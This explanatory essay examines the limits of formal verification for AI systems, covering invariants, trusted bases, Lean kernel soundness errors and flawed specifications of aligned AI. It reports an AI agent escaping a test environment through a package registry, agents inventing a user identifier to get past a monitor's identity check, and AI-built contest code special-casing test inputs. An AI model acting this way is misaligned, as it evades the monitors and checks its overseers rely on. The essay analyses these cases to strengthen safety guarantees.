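# Limits of Formal Verification for AI Systems: Unverified Premises, Oracles and Staged Extension

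## What a formal guarantee says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Researchers have proved a compiler and the core of an operating system correct with this method, and proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would extend it to systems that contain AI models. Such a proof is about a mathematical description of the system, but the people who rely on it care about the running machine. Many of the problems with formal guarantees come from differences between the description and the machine.

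Formal verification begins with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. It also needs a system model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which is distinct from the AI model, the neural network inside an AI product. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that everything the system model can do meets the specification, and a program called a checker, or verifier, accepts or rejects it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small component called the kernel does the final check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Dafny, a verification tool, generates the logical conditions that must hold and passes many of them to an automatic solver. The verdict does not depend on who or what produced the work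 being checked, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes of safety-critical projects involving AI.

A premise is anything that must hold for the conclusion to apply to the deployed system, whether or not it appears in the theorem. Discharging a premise means proving it instead of assuming it, and that proof may well have premises of its own.

A test runs the system on one input and records what happens, so a set of tests samples the possible runs, whereas a proof covers every run that the system model allows. Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Testing every case is infeasible because a machine with only 300 bits of memory can be in 2³⁰⁰ different states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

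### Ten requests and no more

Suppose an operator lets an AI agent use the web but wants it to make at most ten requests. A small program sits between the agent and the network. It stores n, the number of requests it has forwarded, and n is the whole state in the system model. Initially, n = 0. When a request arrives and n is below 10, the program forwards the request and increases n by one. Otherwise, it drops the request and leaves n unchanged. The specification is that n never exceeds 10.

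This specification is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and a record of the run up to that moment is enough to prove it. Here the record would end with the eleventh forwarded request.

If a tester sends eleven requests and sees the last one dropped, then sends a thousand and sees 990 dropped, the tester still knows only about those two runs. To cover every run, the proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. The obvious candidate is n ≤ 10.

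The condition n ≤ 10 holds at the start, when n = 0. Every step preserves it. Suppose n ≤ 10 just before a request arrives. If n is 9 or less, the program forwards the request and the new count is n + 1, which is at most 10. If n is 10, the program drops the request and the count stays at 10. The condition also rules out a violation, which is a state with n > 10.

The condition holds before the first request, and each request preserves it, so by induction it holds after any number of requests. The proof uses no facts about the agent sending them, so it applies whether the agent is a harmless script or an AI model trying hard to escape.

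*täkōFormal* (2026), a project that proves properties of programmable memory hardware, writes the three conditions as formulas, with P for the required property, Inv for the invariant, and Next(s, s′) for "one step can lead from state s to state s′":

- Init(s) ⇒ Inv(s)
- Inv(s) ∧ Next(s, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′)
- Inv(s) ⇒ P(s)

In the example Inv and P are the same condition, but usually they differ. A slightly more realistic system model has both a counter c in the program's memory and the number f of requests actually sent. The specification is now f ≤ 10, but the program's rule checks c, so not every step preserves f ≤ 10. For example, a state with c = 3 and f = 10 satisfies the condition, but the next request takes f to 11. The program never reaches that state, but f ≤ 10 alone does not exclude it. The stronger condition that c = f and f ≤ 10 does. It holds at the start, when both numbers are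 0, and every step preserves it because the numbers rise together and stop at 10. Finding such a condition is one of the hard parts of verifying a large system.

### What the proof leaves open

The operator wanted the agent to make no more than ten requests. The theorem states that a number in a model of the system never exceeds 10, which guarantees the operator's limit only if several other things are true.

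The guarantee assumes complete mediation, which means that every request passes through the program. If the agent can also reach the web another way, such as through a tool that installs software packages, the program's count stays within its limit no matter how many requests the agent makes that way.

The proof implicitly assumes that nothing resets the counter c. If the two-number system model included a step that set c back to 0, that step could lead from c = f = 10 to c = 0 and f = 10, which violates the invariant, and the checker would reject the proof. The checker accepts the proof when the model omits this step, even if the counter is easy to reset on the real machine, perhaps just by restarting the program.

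*Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar flaw in a real server chip, the ThunderX-1. A controller on the chip is supposed to keep ordinary code out of protected memory, and a handful of settings tell it where that memory lies. The researchers wrote a system model from the chip's manual and had a solver search for any way ordinary code could change protected memory within two steps. The solver found one, in which the first step rewrote a setting so that a region became open to everybody, and the second wrote into the protected memory. The controller worked, but ordinary code could change its settings. Marvell, the chip's current vendor, confirmed the flaw, which also affects its current processors, and issued a fix.

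The same work shows the difference between a bounded search and a proof. After the researchers altered the system model so that only trusted code could change the settings, the solver found no violation within two steps. A longer search would still have covered only a fixed number of steps. To cover runs of any length, they needed an invariant, which was that each region is unused, closed to ordinary code, or clear of the protected range. They checked it against the same three conditions used for the request counter. The resulting proof holds for the altered system model but not for the chip as the manual describes it.

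The step rule also tacitly assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If two arrive together when n = 9, and the deployed program reads the counter for both before raising it, both go out and the agent has made eleven requests.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) presents a full-scale example similar to the ten-request program. A security firm sends an AI agent to test a client's websites with a budget of 10,000 requests, and a monitor decides on each action before it happens. The monitor adds the number of requests the action would use to the number used by the actions it has already allowed, and blocks the action if the total exceeds the budget. It also checks that the target is in scope, that the kind of action is allowed and not forbidden, and that findings go only to approved destinations. The proof that the record of allowed actions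 always satisfies these rules is again by induction, and has been checked in Lean. An empty record satisfies the rules, a blocked action leaves the record unchanged, and the monitor adds an action only if it is admissible given the record so far.

A limit on web requests depends on what counts as one request. Before an agent can fetch a web page, its computer usually has to look up the site's address and open an encrypted connection, and an agent may bundle several requests or reuse one connection for many. David and colleagues sensibly count each normalised web request as one unit and treat the address lookup and the connection as preparation. If an operator had meant "no more than 10,000 contacts of any kind with outside machines", the proof would still be valid, but it would not establish that limit.

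The last assumption is that the proof checker is correct. A bug in the checker could let it accept a flawed proof, which would guarantee nothing.

### The four conditions

Kang and Kim (2026) classify these remaining assumptions in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. In logic, a Π₁ statement is a claim that every case passes some mechanical check, as in "no run forwards an eleventh request". A Σ₁ statement is a claim that at least one case does, as in "this sentence has a proof". They argue that an accepted proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe only under four conditions.

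The verifier must be sound, meaning it accepts only genuine derivations. In practice, verifiers can have soundness errors, and Lean's developers fixed several in its kernel in 2026.

The theory in which the proof takes place must be consistent, meaning that it does not prove both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that a program which forwards every request forwards at most ten. Consistency is also enough to ensure that a safety statement such as "no run forwards an eleventh request" is true if the theory proves it. Suppose the theory proves this statement but the statement is false. Then some run forwards an eleventh request after a finite number of steps. A theory with even modest arithmetic can prove the result of any such finite calculation, so the theory also proves that this run exists, and is therefore inconsistent.

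The formal definition of a violation must capture what people mean by one. *claimcheck* (2026) gives a small example of a definition that fails to do this. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a more realistic case. An AI coding agent wrote an encryption routine that always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed every proof obligation (the logical conditions that the verifier requires). Ordinary testing against known answers for the larger versions exposed the error, so neither method is simply better than the other. Tests cover few cases, but these tests compared the program with the published standard,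 while the proof compared it with a faulty reading of that standard.

Finally, the link between the system model and the deployed system, which Kang and Kim call the schema, must be adequate. The schema fixes which channels of the real machine count as inputs and which real events count as violations. It holds only if the deployed system can do nothing that the system model cannot. Their example is the breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment through a package registry. The testers had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but the registry on the real servers could also send requests of its own. A valid proof about the environment as the testers pictured it would not have prevented the escape.

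If any one of the four conditions fails, a system can be unsafe even though its proof was accepted. The proof cannot establish these conditions itself. A verifier kernel that accepts false proofs might also accept a false proof of its own soundness. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a theory that did prove it would be inconsistent. The theorem is stated in terms of the definitions, and the derivation uses them without checking whether they match what anyone intended. The schema does not appear in the derivation at all. It is a claim about cables, registers and running software, so someone has to check it by inspecting them.

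Further work can justify some of these assumptions, for example by proving a kernel correct in another theory or a theory consistent in a stronger one, but then that other theory needs defending. Kang and Kim still think the exchange is worthwhile, and they are persuasive on the first two conditions, because a single statement about consistency covers every proof in the theory and logicians have studied such statements for a century. Neither advantage applies to the fourth condition, which must be justified again for each deployed system and which an attacker can probe directly.

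The work is also divided unevenly among the four conditions. In the ten-request example, complete mediation, the reset and the simultaneous arrivals all belong to the fourth condition, and the meaning of "request" belongs partly to the third and partly to the fourth. Mathematicians avoid most of this work because their theorems don't concern deployed systems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what a user must still trust after the strictest available check: Lean's logic, the kernel, the comparison tool and the sandbox around it, and the absence of human error in the theorem's statement. For their monitor, David and colleagues list the monitor's code, the points where it intercepts actions, and the written contract. Each list describes a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but has not been proved correct. The main attraction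 of the monitor approach is that its trusted base doesn't include the agent or its AI model.

### Three meanings of "oracle"

Writers on verification call a component an oracle when a proof uses its answers without any proof of how it produces them. The word has three uses, two of which are nearly opposite.

In its oldest use in proof assistants, an oracle is a source whose answers the system accepts. Isabelle's *Documentation of oracles and their syntax* (1996) describes how the proof assistant can call an outside program, such as a computer algebra system, and turn its answer into a theorem. The theorem may be false if the answer is wrong, so the user must decide whether to trust the program, and Isabelle records which theorems depend on it. Lean has a similar arrangement for calculations that it runs as compiled code, and it shows the dependence as an extra axiom in the theorem's list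 of assumptions.

The accepted source can be human judgment or the web as well as a program. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful AI model, allows the computation being checked to consult either. Some of its results allow a small fraction of the answers to be wrong, provided that such errors would not change the final output. These results require less than full trust in the source, but they still depend on an assumption about its answers.

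An arbitrary-answer oracle carries no such premise. The proof allows it to return any value of the permitted type, and the conclusion has to hold for all of them, so a bad answer cannot undermine the proof. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats an AI model this way and calls it a "havoc oracle". In its Dafny code, the AI model is a procedure with no body, so the verifier must consider every action that the surrounding software would let the model request. The ten-request program treats its agent similarly. A reader told that a proof "treats the AI as an oracle" therefore has to check whether the guarantee fails when the AI is wrong or holds however wrong the AI is.

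The third use comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. Some questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, have no such procedure. In work published in 1939, Alan Turing imagined a machine that could put such a question to an oracle and receive the right answer in one step. He said almost nothing about what the oracle was, except that it "cannot be a machine" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*). No component of a real system is an oracle in this sense. Theorists use the idea to compare unanswerable questions, by asking which would become answerable if another were. Turing also showed that his original argument applies to machines with an oracle, so there are questions they cannot answer either.

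## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

Most Lean users write only an outline of a proof, often with an AI model's help, and programs called tactics search for the missing steps. The result is a proof term, a complete record of the derivation, which Lean's kernel accepts only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. In *Lean*, their notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A bug in a tactic or a mistake by the AI model should only waste time, because the kernel rejects the faulty proof term.

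Besides its rules of inference, Lean has three standard axioms that much of the mathematics written in it uses. The axiom of choice lets a proof pick an element from any type that has one. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The quotient axiom lets a definition merge equivalent objects into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. An author can add further axioms, and the kernel accepts them without checking that they are true.

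Anyone who relies on a theorem therefore trusts the kernel's code, the software and hardware that run it, the consistency of the logic, and every axiom in the proof. In ordinary use the trusted base is larger, because tactics run in the same process as the kernel, and a malicious tactic can tamper with Lean's memory or with what appears on the screen. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue check marks that suggest Lean has accepted it. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts substrings, which the security firm found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug was not a soundness error in the kernel, but a user looking at the screen could not have known that.

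Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from an unknown source. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term to a file, and has a kernel check that file in a separate process. It also confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The user still has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics.

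### The soundness errors of 2026

A soundness error lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes every statement provable, since anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's release notes from 22 July to 14 September 2026 record eight soundness errors. The five with the fullest descriptions were all found with the help of AI.

| Error | Who found it | First repaired in | Repair |
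|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration could contain a variable that nothing defined | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1 (22 July) | The kernel rejects such declarations |
| The kernel skipped a check on some nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel makes the missing check |
| The result of an equality test depended on earlier tests | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | 4.33.1 (21 August) | The kernel stores the result for each pair separately |
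| The kernel could mistake a proof for ordinary data | Selsam, with internal models | 4.33.1 | The kernel rejects terms that it cannot classify |
| A memory counter could overflow | Selsam, with internal models | 4.33.1 | The runtime freezes an object whose counter overflows |

The error described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) was the least serious, because an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already pass off a bad proof in cruder ways, and comparator was unaffected.

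Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the three errors that Selsam reported, which were first fixed in a release three weeks earlier. The easiest to follow is a confusion between proofs and data. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, two proofs that some number is greater than 2 are equal even if one uses 3 and the other uses 5. Lean must therefore forbid extracting the number from the proof, or 3 would equal 5. To apply this rule, the kernel has to identify which terms are proofs. When it could not determine a term's type, it classed the term as data instead of rejecting it, so a crafted term could bypass the rule.

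The equality error came from the way the kernel stored earlier results to save time. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal never accepts a false equality, but it misses some true ones. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after the first two tests A and C were in the same group and the comparison between them succeeded. A crafted proof used this dependence on the order of tests to build an induction rule whose behaviour did not match its statement, and derived a contradiction from it.

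The memory error was in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory while a program runs, and not in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none are left. The counter, a signed 32-bit number, overflowed after about 2.1 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel read memory that the runtime had already freed, and use this to prove a contradiction.

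Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the remaining three errors and one more that the developers considered a possible soundness problem. Comparator would have stopped two of the three. The developers also added checks where they knew of no exploit. The kernel now verifies the induction rules it generates, and Lean requires a newer version of the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that older versions of that library could give wrong results in rare cases, and that Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions.

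The error of 28 July attracted the most attention. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. According to a post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 25 July Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture with no unfinished steps. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

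Lean's developers point out that the August errors require deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who check only their own work. That is less reassuring when an AI model writes the proof. Kang and Kim prove that a verifier's acceptance is reliable regardless of the quality of the program that proposes candidates, but they assume the check itself is correct. If the check has a flaw, a search that keeps whatever the kernel accepts will keep exploits as well as valid proofs, and a stronger search is more likely to find an exploit. Developers can also use this stronger search ability to find flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

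### The consistency of the logic

A kernel without bugs would still accept false theorems if the logic it implements were inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the logic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

For a theory T that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. If T did prove G, the proof would be a finite object, and its existence could be checked by a calculation in T. T would then prove both G and "G has a proof", which is the negation of G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

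A proof of consistency therefore has to come from a theory that assumes something more. Logicians have proved that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with some added axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. No one has found a contradiction in that theory.

For safety properties, the logic T only needs to be consistent. If T proved that a system was safe and the system then violated the property, the violation would appear in a finite run, as with the eleventh request. T could also prove by calculation that this run occurs, so T would be inconsistent.

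The consistency of a logic is not enough to trust its proofs that something eventually happens. If the checker's theory T is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. Yet the enlarged theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in T will eventually stop, which is false. Trusting a proof that an agent will eventually finish its task or release a resource therefore requires a stronger condition on the logic than trusting a proof that the agent never exceeds a limit.

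### Numerical programs and solvers

Some proofs depend on calculations that are too slow for the kernel, so the author may run them in an outside program. Users of proof assistants have long called such a program an oracle, meaning a source whose answers the system accepts. The author can write the answer into the proof as an axiom or have the program produce a certificate, which is extra information that lets the kernel confirm the answer.

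In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to tighten the known bounds on two mathematical constants. The proofs needed many numerical estimates, which they computed with Arb, a library for interval arithmetic, and entered in Lean as axioms. Lean therefore checked the reasoning but not the estimates. Arb computes a lower and an upper limit for each number and always rounds outwards, so that the true value stays between them.

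Their introductory example, Archimedes' method for approximating π, can show how an axiom affects a proof. Draw a regular polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides inside a circle of radius 1, and let Pₙ be half its perimeter. When n = 0 the polygon is a square and P₀ is about 2.828. As n grows, Pₙ approaches π from below. For positive x, sin x is greater than x − x³/6, and this gives

π − Pₙ < π³ / (96 · 4ⁿ).

The proof needs an upper bound on π to get a plain number on the right. Suppose the author takes the bound π < 3.15 from a numerical program and enters it as an axiom named pi_upper. Since 3.15³/96 is just under 0.326, Lean accepts the theorem that π − Pₙ < 0.326/4ⁿ for every n.

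If the author mistypes the bound as 3.05, the same steps give 0.296 instead of 0.326, and the kernel accepts this theorem too. The theorem is false for the square, where the gap is about 0.313. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, also contains a proof that π > 3.14, which contradicts the mistyped axiom, and from that contradiction Lean can prove any statement.

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems it relies on. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". Lean then issues a warning and includes an axiom called sorryAx in the axiom list of every theorem that relies on the gap.

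| How the bound on π enters the proof | Kernel's verdict | Entry beyond the standard axioms | Resulting theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom: π < 3.15 | Accepts | pi_upper | True |
| Axiom: π < 3.05 | Accepts | pi_upper | False |
| π < 3.15, with "sorry" as its proof | Accepts, with a warning | sorryAx | True, but unproved |
| π < 3.15, proved in Mathlib | Accepts | None | True and proved |

An audit shows a reader which axioms to check, but it lists a mistyped axiom the same way as the correct one, so someone still has to read each axiom and find out whether it is true. Kang and Kim require the theory to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove, because otherwise an author could add whatever axiom the statement needs. A list of permitted axioms, drawn up in advance, enforces this requirement.

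Li and colleagues included such a rule. Their evaluator, an AI agent, accepted an edit only if the Lean proof used the allowed assumptions and a separate check confirmed the numerical bounds. This is a sensible precaution, but the final theorem still depends on Arb's code and on the quantity Arb computed matching the one named in the axiom, and the kernel does not check that match.

A certificate avoids both dependencies. To show that √2 < 1.42 without computing a square root, the kernel can square 1.42, get 2.0164, and check that this exceeds 2. Mathlib's proof that π < 3.15 similarly uses a short list of fractions to bound a series of nested square roots. Finding good fractions takes some effort, but checking them takes only multiplication and comparison.

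Logical solvers can produce certificates too. Suppose a solver reports that no truth values for a and b satisfy all four of the conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b", and "not a or not b". Its certificate can have three steps. The first two conditions imply a, the other two imply not a, and these conclusions contradict each other. For a problem with thousands of variables, the certificate may have millions of steps, but the kernel can still check each one without repeating the search.

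Long certificates are slow to check, so people are tempted to use compiled code instead of the kernel's step-by-step evaluation. That puts the compiler back in the trusted base. Lean users found that this shortcut could be applied to a function that returns random bytes (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). A mathematical function has one value for each input, so a program that returns different values each time it runs can lead to a contradiction. One repair hid the internal definition that had let a proof treat the program as an ordinary mathematical function.

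### Independent and verified checkers

A smaller kernel has less code that could contain errors. Lean 3, the previous version, handled nested data types in code outside the kernel, and no one reported a soundness error in its kernel during its release history. Lean 4's kernel handles these types directly, and the Collatz "disproof" exploited that code. The comparison favours small kernels, although nobody attacked Lean 3 with the AI models of 2026. People have also found soundness errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case.

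Another remedy is to run several kernels written by different people. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Events in 2026 partly support this. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, rejects both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the equality error, and the memory error didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. But like the official kernel, it failed to distinguish proofs from data and accepted the same bogus proof.

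Two checkers can also fail on the same proof for different reasons. Nanoda accepted the Collatz "disproof" even though it did not have the error in Lean's kernel that the proof exploited. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar had written the proof to exploit both that error and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second checker makes an attack harder, but it does not guarantee that a proof is valid if the attacker can study both programs.

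If each of two checkers has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a certain false proof, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 500 chance that they share a mistake that makes both accept it, the chance of a double failure is at least 1 in 500, which is twenty times the chance with independent errors. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a bound for checkers that use random choices. If a single run is right with probability at least 2/3, the majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). Running the same kernel a hundred times on the same proof does not reduce the risk of error in this way, because any bug in the kernel is present in every run.

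Even a count of different checkers can mislead, because some share code. The checker sonanoda correctly rejects all 49 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, but it is a modified copy of nanoda, so its agreement with nanoda is weak evidence. The benchmark now includes a proof based on the equality error, which will expose any checker that repeats that error but not one that makes a new one.

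These questions became pressing in November 2026, when mathematicians had to judge a proof that nobody could read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, and Alpöge published no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full.

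The checks covered several ways the proof could have failed. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replayed every file through Lean's kernel and found that the five main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms. This ruled out hidden assumptions and unfinished steps. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.

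The library's 17 million lines could also have concealed a malicious tactic. The checkers worked on an exported file that contained only the proof, so code in the original could not interfere with them. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on an isolated, offline machine produced an identical file of 61.5 billion bytes. Dozens of other people compiled the library and obtained the same file. These matching builds guard against altered files and faulty hardware, but a kernel bug would have affected all of them.

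Using several different checkers protected against kernel bugs. Nanoda accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, passed every file after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps for five of them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The Collatz case shows that a determined person can get an invalid proof past two checkers. Getting one past five or more, some written in different languages and all freshly tested after the summer's repairs, would be far harder, and it would be very unlikely to happen by accident in an honest proof attempt.

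Con-leche and a further checker, con-ron, add stronger evidence. Each comes with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. This soundness proof covers both bugs in the checker's algorithm and the consistency of Lean's logic, and it needs to be done only once for all later theorems. The guarantee still depends on the program that checked the soundness proof, and on the compiler, runtime and hardware used to compile and run the checker. The overflowing memory counter was an error at the level of compiler, runtime and hardware, so a proof about a checker's source code would not have revealed it.

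## Whether the specification says what was meant

Suppose a company lets an AI agent answer its email and tells the developers that the agent must never send customer data outside the company. Before anyone can prove that the agent obeys this rule, somebody has to turn the rule into a formula. That person must decide what counts as customer data, whether a contractor is inside the company, and whether a summary of a complaint is data about the customer who made it. The answers aren't in the rule as written, and the people who wrote it may never have thought about these questions.

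No proof can certify that the specification matches what the company meant, because a proof connects one formal statement to another and the company's intention is not a formal statement. The developers could write a second, more detailed specification and prove that it implies the first. The attempt might usefully expose a disagreement between the two, but someone would still have to compare one of them with what the company wanted.

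### Three ways for a formula to go wrong

Let Sent be the list of messages the agent has sent, and let C be the set of customer files. A first attempt at the rule might be:

- for every m in Sent: to(m) ∈ Staff, or files(m) ∩ C = ∅

Under the formula, every message must either go to a member of staff or have no customer file attached. This is too weak, because the agent could paste a customer file's contents into the body of a message and send it to anyone, and a proof of the formula would still be valid.

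Weak criteria are most dangerous when a person or program is searching hard for ways to meet them. In the summer of 2026 a programming community held a competition for fast matrix calculations on graphics chips, and some entrants built their programs with AI coding agents. The organisers wanted accuracy on every matrix but tested only 34 cases. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the top five entries, all of which had passed every test. They ran 1,050 more cases from the organisers' generator under the same accuracy checker. The winner, 107 times faster than the standard routine, failed 155 of them. The other four also failed some, while the standard routine failed none. Four of the five entries contained code that recognised the generator's typical matrices and handled them specially.

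Rules about single actions can be similarly weak. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on agents that carry out customers' transactions. Even when a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, the agents in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. Blocked agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing a user identifier to get past an identity check. This is a single study, but a formula could permit the same trick if it required an identifier to be present without requiring it to be the right one.

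A formula can also be vacuously true, which means that it holds only because it has nothing to apply to:

- for every m in Sent: external(m) ⇒ approved(m)

Any statement about every member of an empty list is true. If the system model never adds anything to Sent, perhaps because the real program keeps its outgoing mail in a list with another name, this formula holds in every state, and the checker accepts it whatever the program sends.

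The third mistake is to assume the conclusion. Let Clean(m) mean that message m contains no customer data:

- (for every m in Sent: Clean(m)) ⇒ (for every m in Sent: Clean(m))

A definition can hide the fact that a theorem assumes its conclusion. For example, one could define a "compliant agent" as one whose messages are all clean, and then prove that compliant agents never leak customer data. The theorem is true, but it does not help show that the deployed agent is compliant, which is where all the difficulty lies.

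### A formal definition of an aligned AI

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) contains examples of all three mistakes. It formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean and applies it to AI alignment. The theorem is about choices between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies certain axioms, the theorem guarantees a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

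The application defines a record called AlignedAIPreferences, which contains a ranking that satisfies the axioms, a second ranking that represents human preferences, a condition that the AI defers to humans, and a condition on catastrophic outcomes. Anyone who creates such a record for a particular AI must supply proofs of the conditions, and Li's discussion of alignment supplies none. A theorem that starts "for every aligned AI" therefore assumes deference and safety.

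To apply such a theorem to a real AI, someone would have to show that its behaviour amounts to a single consistent ranking of all lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. They would also have to show that the utility function in the record is the one the AI acts on, that the human ranking reflects what people want, that the list of catastrophic outcomes is complete, and that the AI defers. Lean cannot check any of these claims, which are about a trained network and about people.

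The conditions also differ from Li's explanation of them. Write p ≿ q for "p is at least as good as q" and p ≻ q for "p is strictly better". The safety condition is:

- catastrophic(x) and p(x) > 0 ⇒ there is a lottery q with q ≿ p

According to the explanation, the formula means that whenever a lottery p risks catastrophe, the AI prefers some other lottery q. But the formula allows q to be p itself, and every lottery is at least as good as itself, so even an AI that ranks catastrophe above everything else meets the condition. Changing ≿ to ≻ would help only a little, because a catastrophic outcome could no longer be the AI's favourite but could still be its second choice.

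The deference condition is reversed. With ≿ₕ for the human ranking, it reads:

- (for every r: p ≿ₕ r ⇒ q ≿ₕ r) ⇒ p ≿ q

Suppose people rank a cure, q, above a placebo, p. Then the cure is at least as good as anything the placebo matches or beats, so the formula's left side holds. The formula then requires the AI to rank the placebo at least as high as the cure, but Li's explanation in words has the two lotteries, p and q, in the right order.

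The most serious error is in the continuity axiom. For three lotteries with p ≻ q ≻ r, the usual version requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q and another to be strictly worse. Li's version assumes only that p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, so q can be p itself. Some mixture with a nonzero chance of r must then be strictly better than p. But the independence axiom implies that p is strictly better than every such mixture, and the paper includes a proof of this. The two axioms contradict each other whenever p ≻ r, so no lottery can be strictly better than any other.

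The printed axioms therefore describe only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, so Li's formal version of the theorem applies only to those agents. The original theorem is unaffected. Because the record for an aligned AI includes these axioms, an AI qualifies only if it has no preference between a catastrophe and any other outcome. Such an AI also meets the deference and safety conditions, because p ≿ q holds for every pair. The paper's function that should construct the utilities contains a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, which happens to be correct for these axioms.

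A simple test would have exposed the problem by looking for one agent that prefers one option to another and satisfies all the axioms. Li reports checking that rankings based on expected utility satisfy them, but the printed proof covers only independence. The paper's worked example of continuity uses three strictly ranked lotteries, for which the axiom works as intended.

Li also openly assumes one conclusion as an axiom, that a reward model (a utility function learned from people's comparisons) has a complete and transitive ranking if it fits a consistent set of data. If the ranking compares expected utilities, this follows from ordinary facts about numbers and needs no axiom. But that comparison is only a default, and Lean lets a user replace it with any ranking. For example, the data might contain one comparison, p over a different lottery q, and the ranking might contain only that comparison.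 The axiom implies that this ranking is complete, but it isn't, because it doesn't rank p as at least as good as itself. The axiom therefore leads to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

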